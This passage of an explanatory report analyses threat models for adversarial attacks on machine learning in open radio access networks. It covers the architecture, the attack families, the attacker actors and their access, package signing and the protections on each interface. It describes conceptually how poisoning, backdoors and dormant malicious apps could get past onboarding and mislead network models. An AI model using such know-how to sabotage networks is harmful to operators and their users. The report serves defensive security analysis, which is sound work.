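# Threat models for adversarial attacks on machine learning in open radio access networks

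## Open radio access networks and where machine learning runs in them

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones, cars, sensors and other devices to the operator's core network by radio. Its base stations decide when each device may transmit, on which frequencies and with how much error protection, and pass moving devices from one cell to the next. Spectrum is scarce, so these decisions largely determine how many people a network can serve and how well.

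For most of the history of mobile telephony, operators bought complete base stations. The radio hardware, the processing hardware, the software on both and the protocol between them were specific to one manufacturer, so operators had to buy every extension from the same manufacturer (Kirana, Keyela et al., *ML-Enabled Open RAN*, 2026). An open RAN divides the base station into parts that connect through published interfaces, so an operator can buy the parts from different companies. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange founded in 2018, writes the specifications for the best-known version, O-RAN.

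O-RAN also adds two controllers on which operators can install third-party software, much of which relies on machine learning. This creates a new kind of exposure, because someone who can alter a model or its input data may be able to misdirect the network without breaking into a base station. Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, judge that the closed, single-vendor design had a smaller attack surface, but add that operators can patch a modular network piece by piece. They also cite a forecast by 5G Americas, an industry association, of about 1.3 million Open RAN base stations by the end of the decade.

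### The parts of the network

The architecture divides the base station into three units. The radio unit sits close to the antennas and performs only the first and last steps of signal processing, which keeps it cheap. The distributed unit does the rest of the signal processing and schedules the radio resources, deciding which times and frequencies each device gets. The central unit manages each device's connection, the service quality of its traffic flows and the encryption over the air. *Understanding O-RAN*, a tutorial on the specifications by Polese, Bonati and colleagues (2022), notes that the distributed and central units can run as software on ordinary servers, while the radio unit generally needs dedicated hardware.

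A management layer, which the specifications call Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), sits above these units. Operators use it to configure, monitor and update everything else. It contains the non-real-time controller (non-RT RIC, where RIC stands for "RAN intelligent controller"). The near-real-time controller (near-RT RIC) is separate and usually sits at the edge of the network, closer to the base stations. The two differ mainly in how fast they work. A control loop is one cycle of measuring, deciding and acting, and the architecture has loops at three speeds. The times below come from ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), which republishes the alliance's specification, and the scales come from Polese and colleagues.

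| Loop | Cycle time | Where it runs | Devices under control | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-real-time | 1 second or more | Non-real-time controller | More than 1,000 | Policies, management of models |
| Near-real-time | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Near-real-time controller | More than 100 | Handover, load balancing, slicing |
| Real-time | Under 10 milliseconds | Base station units | About 10 | Radio scheduling, beamforming |

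In 2022 Polese and colleagues treated the real-time loops as a future extension. The 2026 text lists them as part of the architecture, but they run inside the base station units, not on either controller. ETSI also requires a base station to keep providing service, with some loss of optimisation, if the near-real-time controller fails. This requirement limits the damage from a controller crash but helps much less if the controller keeps running and sends bad instructions.

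Third-party software enters the network through applications called xApps, which run on the near-real-time controller, and rApps, which run on the non-real-time controller. An xApp consists of a software image and a descriptor, a file with the parameters for deploying and managing the xApp. The descriptor can also list the types of data the xApp consumes and its control capabilities. rApps can control much the same things as xApps, but more slowly and over a wider area. They also supply forecasts and policy guidance to the near-real-time controller.

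The xApps on the near-real-time controller share a database, which they access through the shared data layer (SDL). It holds information on the connected base stations and devices, including device identities. Sharing is convenient because several xApps need the same measurements, but it also means that a value written by one xApp can become another's input. The specifications include plans for a security subsystem to stop a malicious xApp from leaking data or harming the network, but Polese and colleagues found that its details were still left for further study in 2022.

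Six interfaces matter for what follows:

| Interface | What it connects | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Near-real-time controller and the central and distributed units | Telemetry upwards, control instructions downwards |
| A1 | The two controllers | Policies, supplementary information such as forecasts, and management of models |
| R1 | rApps and the rest of the non-real-time controller | Data and services that rApps consume or produce |
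| O1 | Management layer and the near-real-time controller, central and distributed units | Configuration, performance data, fault reports |
| Y1 | Near-real-time controller and authorised outside consumers | Analytics about the state of the network |
| Open fronthaul | Distributed unit and radio unit | Radio signals, timing, management of the radio unit |

Y1 is a recent addition. Habibi, Mallikarjun and colleagues (2025) say in *Exploring y1 communications and services in O-RAN* that its main purpose is to bring value-added services to O-RAN. The architecture is also changing in other ways. ETSI's text corresponds to version 14 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's document, but the alliance's *59 new or updated O-RAN technical documents released since March 2026* (2026) already lists version 17, whose changes mostly concern management-layer services.

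### From telemetry to a control action

Polese and colleagues use network slicing as a running example of a model at work in their tutorial. Slicing divides one physical network into several virtual ones with different guarantees, such as one for machines that need an answer within milliseconds and another for ordinary browsing. The model decides how many blocks of radio resources each slice receives. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) names the components that such a model passes through.

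Model training begins with telemetry, the measurements that the network reports about itself. These go into a data lake, a large store of raw data. A data host extracts the data the application needs, checks it, and prepares a dataset. A feature store keeps the resulting features, which are the model's inputs. The training host fits the model to this dataset and tests it. If the model performs well enough, it goes into the model catalogue with its metadata and a list of the features it requires.

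The operator deploys the model from the catalogue to a serving host, which Polese and colleagues call the inference host, where it receives live data and produces outputs. The operator can pack the model into the software image of an xApp or rApp, or deliver it as a separate file to an inference environment that passes the outputs to one or more applications. Polese and colleagues describe delivery over O1, whereas ETSI gives A1 its own model management service, so where an attacker could swap a model in transit depends on which interface the network uses.

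The slicing model runs inside an xApp. The distributed unit reports over E2 how many resource blocks the users of each slice have requested, along with latency and throughput. The model uses these figures to compute a new allocation of blocks among the slices, which the xApp sends back over E2 for the distributed unit to apply. The operator monitors performance. If it drops, new telemetry goes back to the training host, and the operator retrains the model on it.

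One model's output can also be another model's input. In another of Polese and colleagues' examples, an rApp forecasts traffic load, one xApp uses the forecast to choose a slicing profile, and a second xApp uses the forecast, the profile and fresh measurements to choose how the base station schedules its users. A false forecast would affect both xApps' decisions, even if nobody had tampered with either xApp.

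### Where training and inference take place

Training and inference can happen in different places. Habler and colleagues distinguish five deployment scenarios, based on the type of learning and how soon the application needs an answer (over a second, 10 milliseconds to a second, or at most 10 milliseconds). Their account of what an attacker would gain in each scenario by compromising each level of the infrastructure implies the following layout.

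| Scenario | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-real-time controller | Non-real-time controller |
| 2 | Non-real-time controller | Near-real-time controller |
| 3 | Near-real-time controller | Near-real-time controller |
| 4 | Non-real-time controller | Central or distributed unit |
| 5 | Central or distributed unit | Central or distributed unit |

The fifth row needs a caveat. Habler and colleagues write that the central and distributed units may host inference only, yet in scenario 5 they credit an attacker on those units with full access to the training data, which makes little sense unless training happens there. They themselves note that O-RAN was at an early stage and that their layouts rest partly on best practice. Running models on these units was in any case a plan for later: Polese and colleagues report that the specifications left it for further study. The general 5G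 standard, 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, now allows for something like scenario 4, with training in the management system and inference in the base station. (3GPP is the body that standardises cellular networks.)

The layout determines which controllers an attacker must compromise to reach both the training data and the live model. In scenario 2 they sit on different controllers, so a foothold on the near-real-time controller does not by itself give access to the training data. In scenario 3 the same foothold might give access to both. An attacker may also be able to observe a model without compromising the controller it runs on. In scenario 1 the model runs on the non-real-time controller, but according to Habler and colleagues, someone who controls the near-real-time controller could still obtain the model's input features and confidence scores.

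### Three applications

Much of the discussion of attacks on O-RAN turns on a few applications, and three of them cover most of the relevant differences.

Interference classification detects whether another transmitter is disturbing a signal. Polese and colleagues describe one scheme in which a neural network inside the distributed and radio units analyses raw signal samples and recognises Wi-Fi users in a shared band, so that the network can adapt its configuration to avoid them. They count interference recognition among the tasks that need a control loop shorter than 10 milliseconds. A classifier can also run as an xApp, but it then works more slowly and can use only the signal data or measurements that reach the near-real-time controller. When it reports interference, the network can add redundancy to protect its transmissions. If the classifier misses interference, users lose data, and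 if it raises a false alarm, they get a lower speed than the channel would allow.

The traffic steering application assigns each device to a cell. The nearest cell may be crowded, so a model uses the current state of the cells to predict the quality of experience the device would have in other cells. Quality of experience is a measure of how good the service seems to the user. The application moves the device if the model predicts better service in another cell. Habler and colleagues use this application as their main example and demonstrate an attack on the version in O-RAN's open-source reference software.

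A power-saving application uses a model to forecast the load of each cell, puts lightly loaded cells to sleep, and wakes them when demand returns. Base stations and their radio components use most of a cellular network's electricity, and many of them carry little traffic at night. The work suits an rApp because load usually changes over minutes and hours. Each decision applies to a whole cell, so a single wrong one can affect everyone in the area.

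### Threats, attacks and threat models

WG11, the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security work group, maintains a catalogue of threats to O-RAN, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025). Its terms have narrower meanings than in everyday speech, and many come from the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. In the catalogue, an asset is any data, interface or component of value to the system. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit. A threat is a circumstance or event that could cause harm through an information system, and an attack is the realisation of a specific threat.

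Machine learning fits this scheme with an adjusted meaning of "vulnerability". Habler and colleagues use the word for the inherent possibility of systematically manipulating a model's input. A model can have this weakness even if its code is correct, so the weakness is harder to fix than the programming mistakes that often cause vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

A threat model specifies who might attack, what they can reach, what they know, and what they want to achieve or what harm would follow. In the power-saving rApp, for example, the model and the load measurements are assets. The vulnerability might be that a modest change in reported load is enough to reverse the model's output. The threat is that somebody with write access to those measurements could put busy cells to sleep, and the attack is the act of doing so. The threat model has to specify who could obtain that write access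 and through which interface, how much they would need to know about the model, and how many users would lose service. Without these details, an operator can infer little about its risk from a finding that the model "can be fooled".

Researchers sort attacks on machine learning into families. Most of the examples below follow Habler and colleagues, who illustrate the attacks with the model that predicts quality of experience. The backdoor example is similar but is not theirs.

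| Family | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters the input of a trained model so that it gives a wrong output | The model rates an excellent signal as poor |
| Poisoning | Alters training data, labels or the model itself so that the deployed model behaves wrongly | The model sends every device to the same cell |
| Backdoor | Poisons a model so that it misbehaves only when the input contains a chosen trigger | Predictions are normal except for devices that report a certain pattern |
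| Model extraction | Collects a model's answers in order to build a copy | A replica of the quality-of-experience model |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a particular record was in the training data | Evidence that a certain device had used a certain cell |
| Data reconstruction | Recovers training records from the model | The times at which a device had poor service |
| Resource exhaustion | Makes the model consume more time or computing power per answer | Predictions arrive late |

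Evasion, poisoning and backdoors corrupt what the network does. Extraction, membership inference and reconstruction reveal information, and a stolen copy of the model can help an attacker prepare evasion. Resource exhaustion deserves more attention in a RAN than in many other settings because a correct answer is of little use to a near-real-time loop if it arrives after the deadline.

### Telling evasion from poisoning

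Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the model. Suppose an attacker lowers the load figures for a busy cell. In an evasion attack, the false figures go to the serving host, and the model produces wrong output until it receives correct figures again. In a poisoning attack, the false figures go to the training host, the next model is trained on them, and it keeps making errors after the attacker has left. The remedy for poisoning is to find the bad data and retrain, or to return to an older model from the catalogue.

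Some papers on O-RAN use "poisoning" to describe an attacker overwriting telemetry in the shared data layer shortly before an xApp reads it, presumably because the database then contains bad data. By the definitions above, this is evasion if the data are used only for inference. The label matters because an operator who reads "poisoning" may start screening training sets, which would not protect against changes to live input.

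Evasion and poisoning can overlap. Operators retrain on telemetry from the running network, so a false record that causes an evasion today may enter the training data next month and poison the following version of the model, whether or not the attacker planned it. The delay can nearly disappear with online learning, in which a deployed model updates itself on incoming data. The serving host handles online learning in Habler and colleagues' pipeline. Kirana and colleagues find that reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, is widely used in O-RAN because it can keep adapting to changing conditions. If a system keeps learning after deployment, a single manipulated measurement can cause a wrong action and also change the model that will choose the next action.

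## Who the attackers are and what access they have

In a threat model, access means what an attacker can read, write or query, and at which stage of the machine learning model's lifecycle. Read access lets an attacker see data such as telemetry or training records, and write access lets them change it. Query access lets them submit inputs to the model and see its answers, with or without confidence scores (the probability the model assigns to each possible answer). The stage matters because write access to live input allows evasion, while write access to training data allows poisoning.

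For the power-saving rApp, the combinations look like this:

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Obtain the past load records from which the model learns | Watch the load figures that reach the model now |
| Write | Insert false records, change labels or replace the model | Change the load figures before the model reads them |
| Query | Try out a version of the model before the operator deploys it | Submit load figures and see which cells the model would put to sleep |

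Attackers often have some kinds of access and not others. A malicious rApp on the same controller might be able to see the load figures and the model's decisions but have no permission to change anything. It could collect the data it needs to imitate the model, but would need further access to mislead it.

### Eight kinds of access

Habler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access to a model and six kinds of access to data.

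| Kind of access | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Score-based query | The model's answers, with its confidence in each class |
| Decision-based query | The final decision only |
| Training data | The processed dataset on the training host, with the exact features and samples |
| Feature data | The raw data and the functions that turn them into features |
| Raw data | The raw data that the training host uses |
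| Sensor data | The ability to manipulate what one or more user devices send |
| Labelled data | The ability to change the labels of training records |
| Surrogate data | A separate dataset that resembles the training data |

The list mixes reading with writing. Access to sensor data or labels means the ability to change them, while access to training data is defined as knowing the features and samples. But the description of poisoning uses this same category for an attacker who can write to the dataset. An operator who gave a supplier a read-only copy of the training set would therefore look as exposed to poisoning as one who let the supplier edit it. Surrogate data is different again, because the attacker may be able to get it without touching the operator's network.

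A company that delivers a finished model can change the model. Neither of the two kinds of model access covers this ability, so a threat model for O-RAN needs to record it separately.

Small differences in access can determine which attacks are possible. According to Habler and colleagues, an attacker who searches for an evasive input by querying the target model needs its confidence scores. An attacker who prepares the input on a surrogate model needs only occasional decisions from the target, without scores, but also needs a dataset that resembles the training data. Both kinds of poisoning they describe require write access to the training set, regardless of how much the attacker knows about the model.

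### Six actors

Habler and colleagues then ask who could have this access, and name six actors.

The application developer writes xApps or rApps. Habler and colleagues assume that the developer can compromise only their own application, but fully controls its container, a software package that runs separately from others on the same machine. The developer's access depends on the application's job. An application that collects data exposes raw data, one that trains models exposes the training set, and one that serves a model exposes the model's features and confidence scores.

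The infrastructure developer writes the platform that the applications run on, including message routing, database communication and the software for the A1, E2 and O1 interfaces. An attacker who compromises the platform controls every application on it, but their access still depends on which controller the platform belongs to and on the deployment scenario.

The container provider supplies the software that runs the containers, and the hardware provider supplies the machines. Habler and colleagues treat both as having access to everything in every scenario because they assume, for simplicity, that one company supplies all the container software and one company supplies all the hardware. The assumption is odd for O-RAN, which is meant to let operators mix suppliers. A provider that supplied only one controller would have less access.

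The user device is a phone, car or sensor connected to the network. It can change its own behaviour and the measurements it sends. The data or model provider supplies training data, a trained model or both. This group also includes companies that label or verify data.

Habler and colleagues summarise the access of each actor in a table, which reduces to the following:

| Actor | Data access | Model access |
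|---|---|---|
| Application developer | From none to training data, depending on the component | Scores, if the component serves the model or uses its output |
| Infrastructure developer | From none to training data, depending on the platform and scenario | Scores or none, depending on the same |
| Container provider | Training data | Scores |
| Hardware provider | Training data | Scores |
| User device | Sensor data | Decisions |
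| Data or model provider | Sensor data | Decisions |

The last row of the table looks like a mistake, because it gives the data or model provider the same access and knowledge as a phone. In their text, Habler and colleagues assume that this provider has full knowledge and control of the training set, the training process and the model. According to the caption, the table shows the capability that is hardest to obtain for each actor, which can hardly be sensor data for someone who controls the training set.

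The text adds that the provider may own user devices and can change how they behave. The table row may describe only this part of the provider's access, or someone may have copied the row above. Either way, the text is the better guide, because a company that trains a model can poison it before the operator receives it. Ranking the actors by the table would put model suppliers at the bottom, next to phones, when they should be near the top.

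These actors are roles in the system, and the people who fill them need not be hostile. Habler and colleagues assume that developers and providers may harm the network unknowingly, because an outsider has broken into their systems. They cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached a software company's customers through its updates. The outsiders they consider range from amateurs with ready-made tools to nation states.

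### Other ways to divide the attackers

Riggio (2026), in *Mapping the rApp Attack Surface*, covers only the non-real-time controller and describes five adversaries: a malicious vendor, a compromised build pipeline, an over-privileged but benign rApp, an attacker who exploits the environment in which rApps run, and one who exploits the administrative management plane. (A build pipeline is the chain of tools that turns a developer's code into a finished package.)

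In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) divide attackers into only two groups. Internal attackers are malicious xApps and rApps already installed on a controller. External attackers control nothing on the controllers but exploit interfaces or exposed traffic. The researchers assume that both groups can obtain telemetry or model outputs through legitimate or leaked access.

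| Attacker | Habler and colleagues | Riggio | Gajjar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor that ships a malicious application | Application developer | Malicious vendor | Internal |
| Intruder in an honest vendor's build system | Application developer, as a route for an outsider | Compromised build pipeline | Internal |
| Honest rApp with too much access | No separate category | Over-privileged benign rApp | A weakness rather than an adversary |
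| Intruder in the container software | Container provider | Attacker in the execution environment | No separate category |
| Intruder with administrative access | No separate category | Attacker in the management plane | No separate category |
| Malicious or compromised source of outside data | Data or model provider | No separate category | External |
| Malicious consumer of analytics over Y1 | No separate category | Outside his scope | External |
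| Ordinary phone | User device | Outside his scope | No separate category |

Habler and colleagues call an attacker "internal" if it is a stakeholder in the system, such as a developer or hardware supplier, and they class a nation state as external. Gajjar and colleagues instead use the word to describe where the hostile software runs. Their example of a motivated attacker is an entity linked to a nation state, which might publish a power-saving app with a hidden purpose. Under their definition, this attacker becomes internal once an operator installs the app.

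Riggio's division is more useful for deciding which controls would detect an attack. The malicious vendor and the compromised build pipeline both exploit the platform's trust in applications it has accepted. The policy service, the data service and the authorisation checks can all work as designed during the attack. Habler and colleagues put both cases under the application developer, which is fine for working out what the attacker can reach but doesn't distinguish a vendor who intends harm from one whose build pipeline has been compromised.

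Version 5 of the threat catalogue from the O-RAN ALLIANCE's WG11 assumes that administrators, integrators, operators and orchestrators are trustworthy and properly trained, and that passwords and other secrets stored in external systems are protected. These assumptions exclude a dishonest administrator and at least some cases of stolen administrative credentials, so the analysis largely leaves out Riggio's fifth adversary. The assumption that administrators are trustworthy is in tension with the catalogue's endorsement of "zero trust", a set of security principles which assumes that an adversary may always be present in the network.

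### The rApp with too much access

An over-privileged rApp is a non-malicious application that can reach more data or functions than its job requires. Riggio still counts it as an adversary. He argues that anomaly detection cannot reliably distinguish an rApp that accumulates unnecessary telemetry from one that is doing its job, because the operator has authorised the access in both cases. The operator therefore has to restrict access earlier, when deciding what the rApp may reach.

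He illustrates the problem with a hypothetical operator that runs twelve rApps from eight vendors. During a hurried rollout, the operator lets an energy-saving rApp read load figures and handover records from the entire network, although it needs much less. Six months later, an outsider exploits a flaw in the software that runs the rApp's container and gains all the rApp's permissions. The platform already delivers fresh telemetry to the rApp every minute, so the intruder can copy the data without making any suspicious requests. After several months, the intruder combines the handover records with mobility data from commercial sources and reconstructs the movements of selected people.

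In this scenario the outsider does the harm, and the excessive permissions determine how much the outsider gets. It therefore seems clearer to record over-privilege under access, and to ask what someone who took over each application could do. This also avoids a gap in the other two schemes. Habler and colleagues derive an application developer's access from the component's function, so an rApp with permissions beyond its function would look safer than it is. Gajjar and colleagues discuss loose permissions, but as a weakness for malicious applications to exploit.

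Some harm needs no attacker. A non-malicious rApp might store personal data that it should never have received, or a faulty one might overwrite measurements that it had no reason to change. WG11's definition of a threat covers both cases, although neither is an attack. An operator who plans only for hostile actors will miss them.

### The phone that queries a model by being served

Habler and colleagues classify the phone as having decision-based query access because the model's decisions affect it. That is quite a broad definition of a query.

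In traffic steering, a phone reports the signal strength it measures, and the network either moves it to another cell or leaves it where it is. An attacker who controls the phone learns something from the result, but the model also uses the current state of the cells, which the attacker can neither choose nor see. If the phone sends the same report twice and the network moves it only once, the cause may be a change in other users' traffic. If the network doesn't move the phone, the attacker cannot tell whether the model chose the current cell or something else in the network prevented the move. An attacker with true query access would control the model's whole input and see its output directly.

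A phone has even less access to the power-saving rApp. The phone's traffic is a tiny part of a cell's load, and it can observe only that a cell has disappeared, perhaps an hour later. An interference classifier is an easier target because a device that transmits an interfering signal directly affects the model's input and may notice that the network has changed its error protection.

A phone can write a small part of the model's input and observes the result only indirectly. An attacker with one phone therefore cannot use the query-based evasion that Habler and colleagues describe, which requires the model's scores. The attacker could still prepare the attack on a surrogate model, but would have to find suitable data elsewhere. An attacker with many devices could do more, and the definition of sensor data access allows for this.

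A threat model should still include attackers who use phones, because anyone can buy a phone, and the attacker needs no contract with the operator and no approved software. Of the three papers, only the one by Habler and colleagues includes this attacker. Gajjar and colleagues consider attackers who transmit misleading radio signals, but these attackers first learn about the network through an interface such as Y1, which an ordinary subscriber cannot use.

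### How a malicious application gets in

An operator first onboards an application, which means that the platform validates the package and registers it. The operator then deploys the application and connects it to the services it needs. For xApps, ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) describe how each running copy receives a certificate, a signed digital file that links its identity to a cryptographic key:

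1. The operator's provisioning system gives the xApp the address and root certificate of the near-real-time controller, along with an initial credential.
2. The xApp opens an encrypted connection and uses the root certificate to check that it has reached the real controller.
3. It generates a private key and a matching public key, then sends the controller its credential and a request for a certificate.
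4. The controller checks the credential, confirms that the xApp holds the private key, and gives it a unique identifier.
5. The operator's certificate authority issues a certificate that contains this identifier.
6. From then on the xApp uses the certificate to prove its identity when it asks the controller for services.

rApps also identify themselves with certificates, according to Gajjar and colleagues, though it is the management layer that checks them.

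This procedure makes it hard for an outsider to connect unapproved software to the controller or impersonate an approved xApp, but it doesn't establish that an approved xApp is harmless. A malicious application that the operator has chosen to install will complete all six steps and receive a valid certificate. Its permissions, including its rights in the shared data layer, then determine what it can do.

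The attacker's main task is therefore to get the operator to choose the application. A vendor may be hostile from the start. An intruder may insert code into an honest vendor's build pipeline, or into a library or training dataset that the vendor uses. An attacker may also alter the finished package before it reaches the operator.

Testing may not reveal any of this. Gajjar and colleagues cite a security review in which the NTIA, a US government agency, states that dormant code, outdated libraries and backdoors often escape detection during onboarding and cause harm later. They add that most controller implementations do not monitor running applications. They also compare the expected market for xApps and rApps with phone app stores, where malicious apps often reach many users despite vetting. The comparison is fair for detection, but an operator installs far fewer applications than a phone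 owner and can examine each more closely.

Riggio gives a hypothetical example of such an attack. A mid-sized operator buys a slice-management rApp from a vendor with a good record, unaware that intruders compromised the vendor's build pipeline months earlier. The operator checks the package's descriptor and runs basic functional tests. The malicious code passes both checks because it stays inactive for a set time after deployment and then waits for particular load conditions. Once active, it slowly shifts resources away from the operator's most profitable business customers.

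### Package signing

A digital signature lets the operator check who produced a package and whether anybody has changed it since. Riggio writes that the O-RAN specifications do not make signing mandatory for rApps. Gajjar and colleagues list signed packages among the protections that O-RAN already has.

The current requirements contradict Riggio. In a summary of its security group's work, the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) states that vendors must sign "applications" and that the management layer must validate the signatures. The summary refers to version 14 of the alliance's security requirements, dated February 2026, three months before Riggio submitted his article. The requirements that ETSI published in 2025 define an application package as including both xApps and rApps, and apply a common set of package rules to both.

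Gajjar and colleagues are right about the substance but appear to cite the wrong control. They cite SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-1 for the validation of signed packages. In ETSI's 2025 text, that number refers to mutual authentication between xApps and the controller's programming interfaces, which protects the connection rather than the package.

Operators had been asking for something similar for years. Deutsche Telekom's *Open RAN Technical Priority Document* (2023) reports that five operators agreed on requirements for the cloud platform that hosts O-RAN software, including certified, signed and validated packages.

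Still, some platforms in use may not enforce a mandatory requirement. The O-RAN ALLIANCE is setting up an assurance programme so that independent testers can certify products. Its plans for 2026 cover the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management layer, which contains the non-real-time controller. They do not cover the near-real-time controller. The only assurance scheme among the new titles the alliance announced in July 2026 was for the radio unit.

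More importantly, a signature does not show what the software does. The vendor will unknowingly sign a malicious package if intruders control the build pipeline, and a malicious vendor's signature will still be genuine. Riggio acknowledges this limit when he recommends signing. So although he is wrong about the rule, correcting him removes only one of the routes above, altering a package after the vendor has signed it.

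The alliance also requires vendors to supply a signed list of the components in their software, which helps operators find libraries with known flaws. The list is less likely to expose deliberately hidden code. The alliance says that supply chain protections need further specifications.

### Deployment and the evidence from breaches

It is unclear how many operators already run third-party applications on these controllers. The alliance polled its member operators in early 2025 and concluded from their priorities that they were moving from evaluating O-RAN to deploying it. At the end of that year, Gajjar and colleagues still described its adoption as impending, and in July 2026 Riggio wrote that large-scale deployment had yet to mature.

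None of them gives the number of live networks that use either controller. Riggio says that the near-real-time controller has the more mature open-source version and has attracted more security research, but neither point shows how widely it is used commercially. Forecasts of Open RAN base stations do not help much either, because a base station can have open interfaces without taking instructions from an xApp. In July 2026 the alliance still listed a specification of its onboarding service among its new titles, which suggests that the procedures for bringing in outside software are not yet settled. It is therefore unclear how many networks a malicious application could reach.

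Breaches elsewhere in telecommunications give some indication of how attackers get access. Gajjar and colleagues cite three:

| Company | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Virgin Media O2, United Kingdom | A 4G misconfiguration exposed the locations and types of devices | Poor access controls |
| NTT Com, Japan | Intruders obtained information on nearly 18,000 organisations | Not certain; possibly stolen credentials, weak authentication, unpatched systems or misconfigured devices |
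| SK Telecom, South Korea | Malware led to a leak of 26.96 million user data records | Inadequate protection of SIM data |

The chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reportedly said in 2025 that basic flaws such as default passwords cause a large share of breaches in the sector.

These cases support the view that attackers often get in through ordinary security failures. They also suggest that the catalogue's assumptions about trained administrators and protected credentials are optimistic. The Virgin Media O2 case resembles the over-privileged rApp in that the system gave out more information than it should have.

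The three incidents are much weaker evidence about attacks on models. As Gajjar and colleagues describe them, all three exposed information, and none involved a third-party application on a RAN controller. They show that outsiders can gain read access to a telecom company's data. An attacker who wants to mislead a model needs write access to its inputs or training data, and the incidents don't show how often attackers obtain that.

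The record of software flaws is also uneven. Gajjar and colleagues cite an audit of community-developed controller software that found built-in passwords, unsafe default settings and poor input checking. Riggio searched the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities for entries matching the threats to rApps he describes, and found none specific to rApps for policy manipulation or telemetry theft. He attributes this to a lack of research on the non-real-time controller and reasonably warns against reading it as a sign of safety, but the missing entries don't support a high estimate of the risk either.

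This evidence does not show whether anyone has attacked a machine learning model in an operator's live O-RAN network. Habler and colleagues demonstrated their attack on open-source reference software, Gajjar and colleagues used a testbed and an emulator, and Riggio describes his scenarios as illustrative. An attack might also go unrecognised. In Riggio's slice-management scenario, the business customers notice their service getting worse, but the operator blames seasonal growth in demand and starts planning for more capacity.

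## How each interface exposes models and data

An attacker can exploit an interface from the middle, by reading or changing messages between the two parties, or from one end, as a party to the connection. The attacker at one end could be an xApp that the operator installed or a base station that an intruder has taken over. Most of the protections that WG11 requires for the interfaces work well against interception but do much less against an attacker at one end.

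### What encryption does and where it stops

Most O-RAN interfaces use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web traffic. The two parties agree on secret keys, encrypt their messages and attach a check value to each one. An interceptor without the keys can't read a load figure, and if they change it, the check fails and the receiver rejects the message. They can still block the traffic. In mutual TLS, both parties also present certificates that prove who they are. IPsec provides similar protection at a lower level, for all traffic between two machines.

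Encryption and the check value protect data only until it reaches the application. The power-saving rApp needs load figures in readable form, so a malicious version of it can copy them elsewhere. If it sends back a false forecast, the message will still pass the check, which proves only that nobody altered it after the sender wrote it.

Operators therefore also need authorisation, which determines what each party may do once it has proved its identity. O-RAN mostly uses OAuth 2.0, a standard in which a server gives an application a token listing the services it may use. A token can prevent the power-saving rApp from accessing handover records, but it can't prevent the rApp from misusing the load figures it needs to function.

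### The air interface, the fronthaul and E2

The air interface connects phones and other devices to the base station. Devices send user traffic and reports of the signal strength they measure, and the base station sends traffic and instructions back. Anyone with a suitable receiver can listen. The O-RAN ALLIANCE notes in its threat catalogue that cheap software radios can decode important details of a network's configuration, which help attackers prepare other attacks. A device can alter a model's input by sending false reports, and a jammer can alter it by disturbing the signal that the network measures. Both are evasion attacks, and they become poisoning attacks if the operator later trains a model on the recorded data.

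3GPP specifies the encryption on the air interface, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE's summary of interface protections does not cover it. Encryption would not help much against the attacking phone, which has valid keys, or the jammer, which needs none.

The open fronthaul, between the radio unit and the distributed unit, carries four kinds of traffic, called planes: control messages, user signals, timing and management. An attacker with access to the cable could carry out an evasion attack by altering signal samples before an interference classifier in the distributed unit analyses them. False timing or control messages would more likely interrupt service than mislead a model. *End-to-End O-RAN Security Architecture, Threat Surface, Coverage* (2023) also lists interception of the management plane as a threat that could affect both controllers and their applications.

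The fronthaul has the least mandatory encryption of these interfaces. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026), its management plane uses TLS or SSH, a protocol for secure remote administration. MACsec, which encrypts a single network link, is optional on the other three planes, although the alliance also lists an identity check for any equipment that connects to a port. User traffic is encrypted separately between the device and the central unit. This protects the content but would not stop somebody from altering the raw samples that a classifier analyses, because the distributed unit processes them before the central unit can check anything.

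To obtain telemetry from the base station units over E2, an xApp has to subscribe to it, and *xDevSM* (2026), a paper on a framework for building xApps, sets out the steps:

1. The xApp asks a base station unit which measurements it offers and selects the ones it needs.
2. It sends a subscription request that names these measurements and the event that should trigger a report.
3. If the unit accepts, it sends the measurements each time the event occurs.

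Some report types cover the whole unit, while others cover one device or several named devices. An xApp with the right to subscribe can therefore read data about individual users. Reports are usually sent one second apart, according to *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025).

*KPI Poisoning* (2025) describes how an attacker can falsify E2 measurements by changing reports in transit or by sending false ones from a base station unit the attacker controls. If the false measurements show a high-priority service using few resource blocks, the controller may take some away. Despite the paper's title, this is evasion rather than poisoning unless the measurements are also used for training. An xApp with control rights can also send harmful instructions over E2 without deceiving any model. Gajjar and colleagues cite a demonstration in which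 signed xApps used unguarded E2 functions to extract data or manipulate scheduling.

WG11 requires IPsec on E2, which would stop the interceptor but not the compromised base station. The alliance's 2026 summary lists an authorisation mechanism for A1, O1, Y1 and R1, but apparently none for E2. This may matter less than it seems, because E2 connects machines, and the controller can decide separately which xApps may subscribe or send instructions. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) now also requires the controller to validate what it receives over E2, and requires similar checks on the fronthaul's control and timing planes. Validation can reject a malformed message or an impossible value, but it is much less likely to catch a busy cell that reports a plausible but false load of 20%.

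### The shared data layer and Y1

The shared data layer is on the same controller as the xApps that use it, so there may be no cable for an attacker to tap. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (Ganiyu, Ron and colleagues, 2025) describes the version from the O-RAN Software Community, which writes open-source reference software for O-RAN. This version gives xApps simple commands for storing and retrieving values without direct access to the underlying database.

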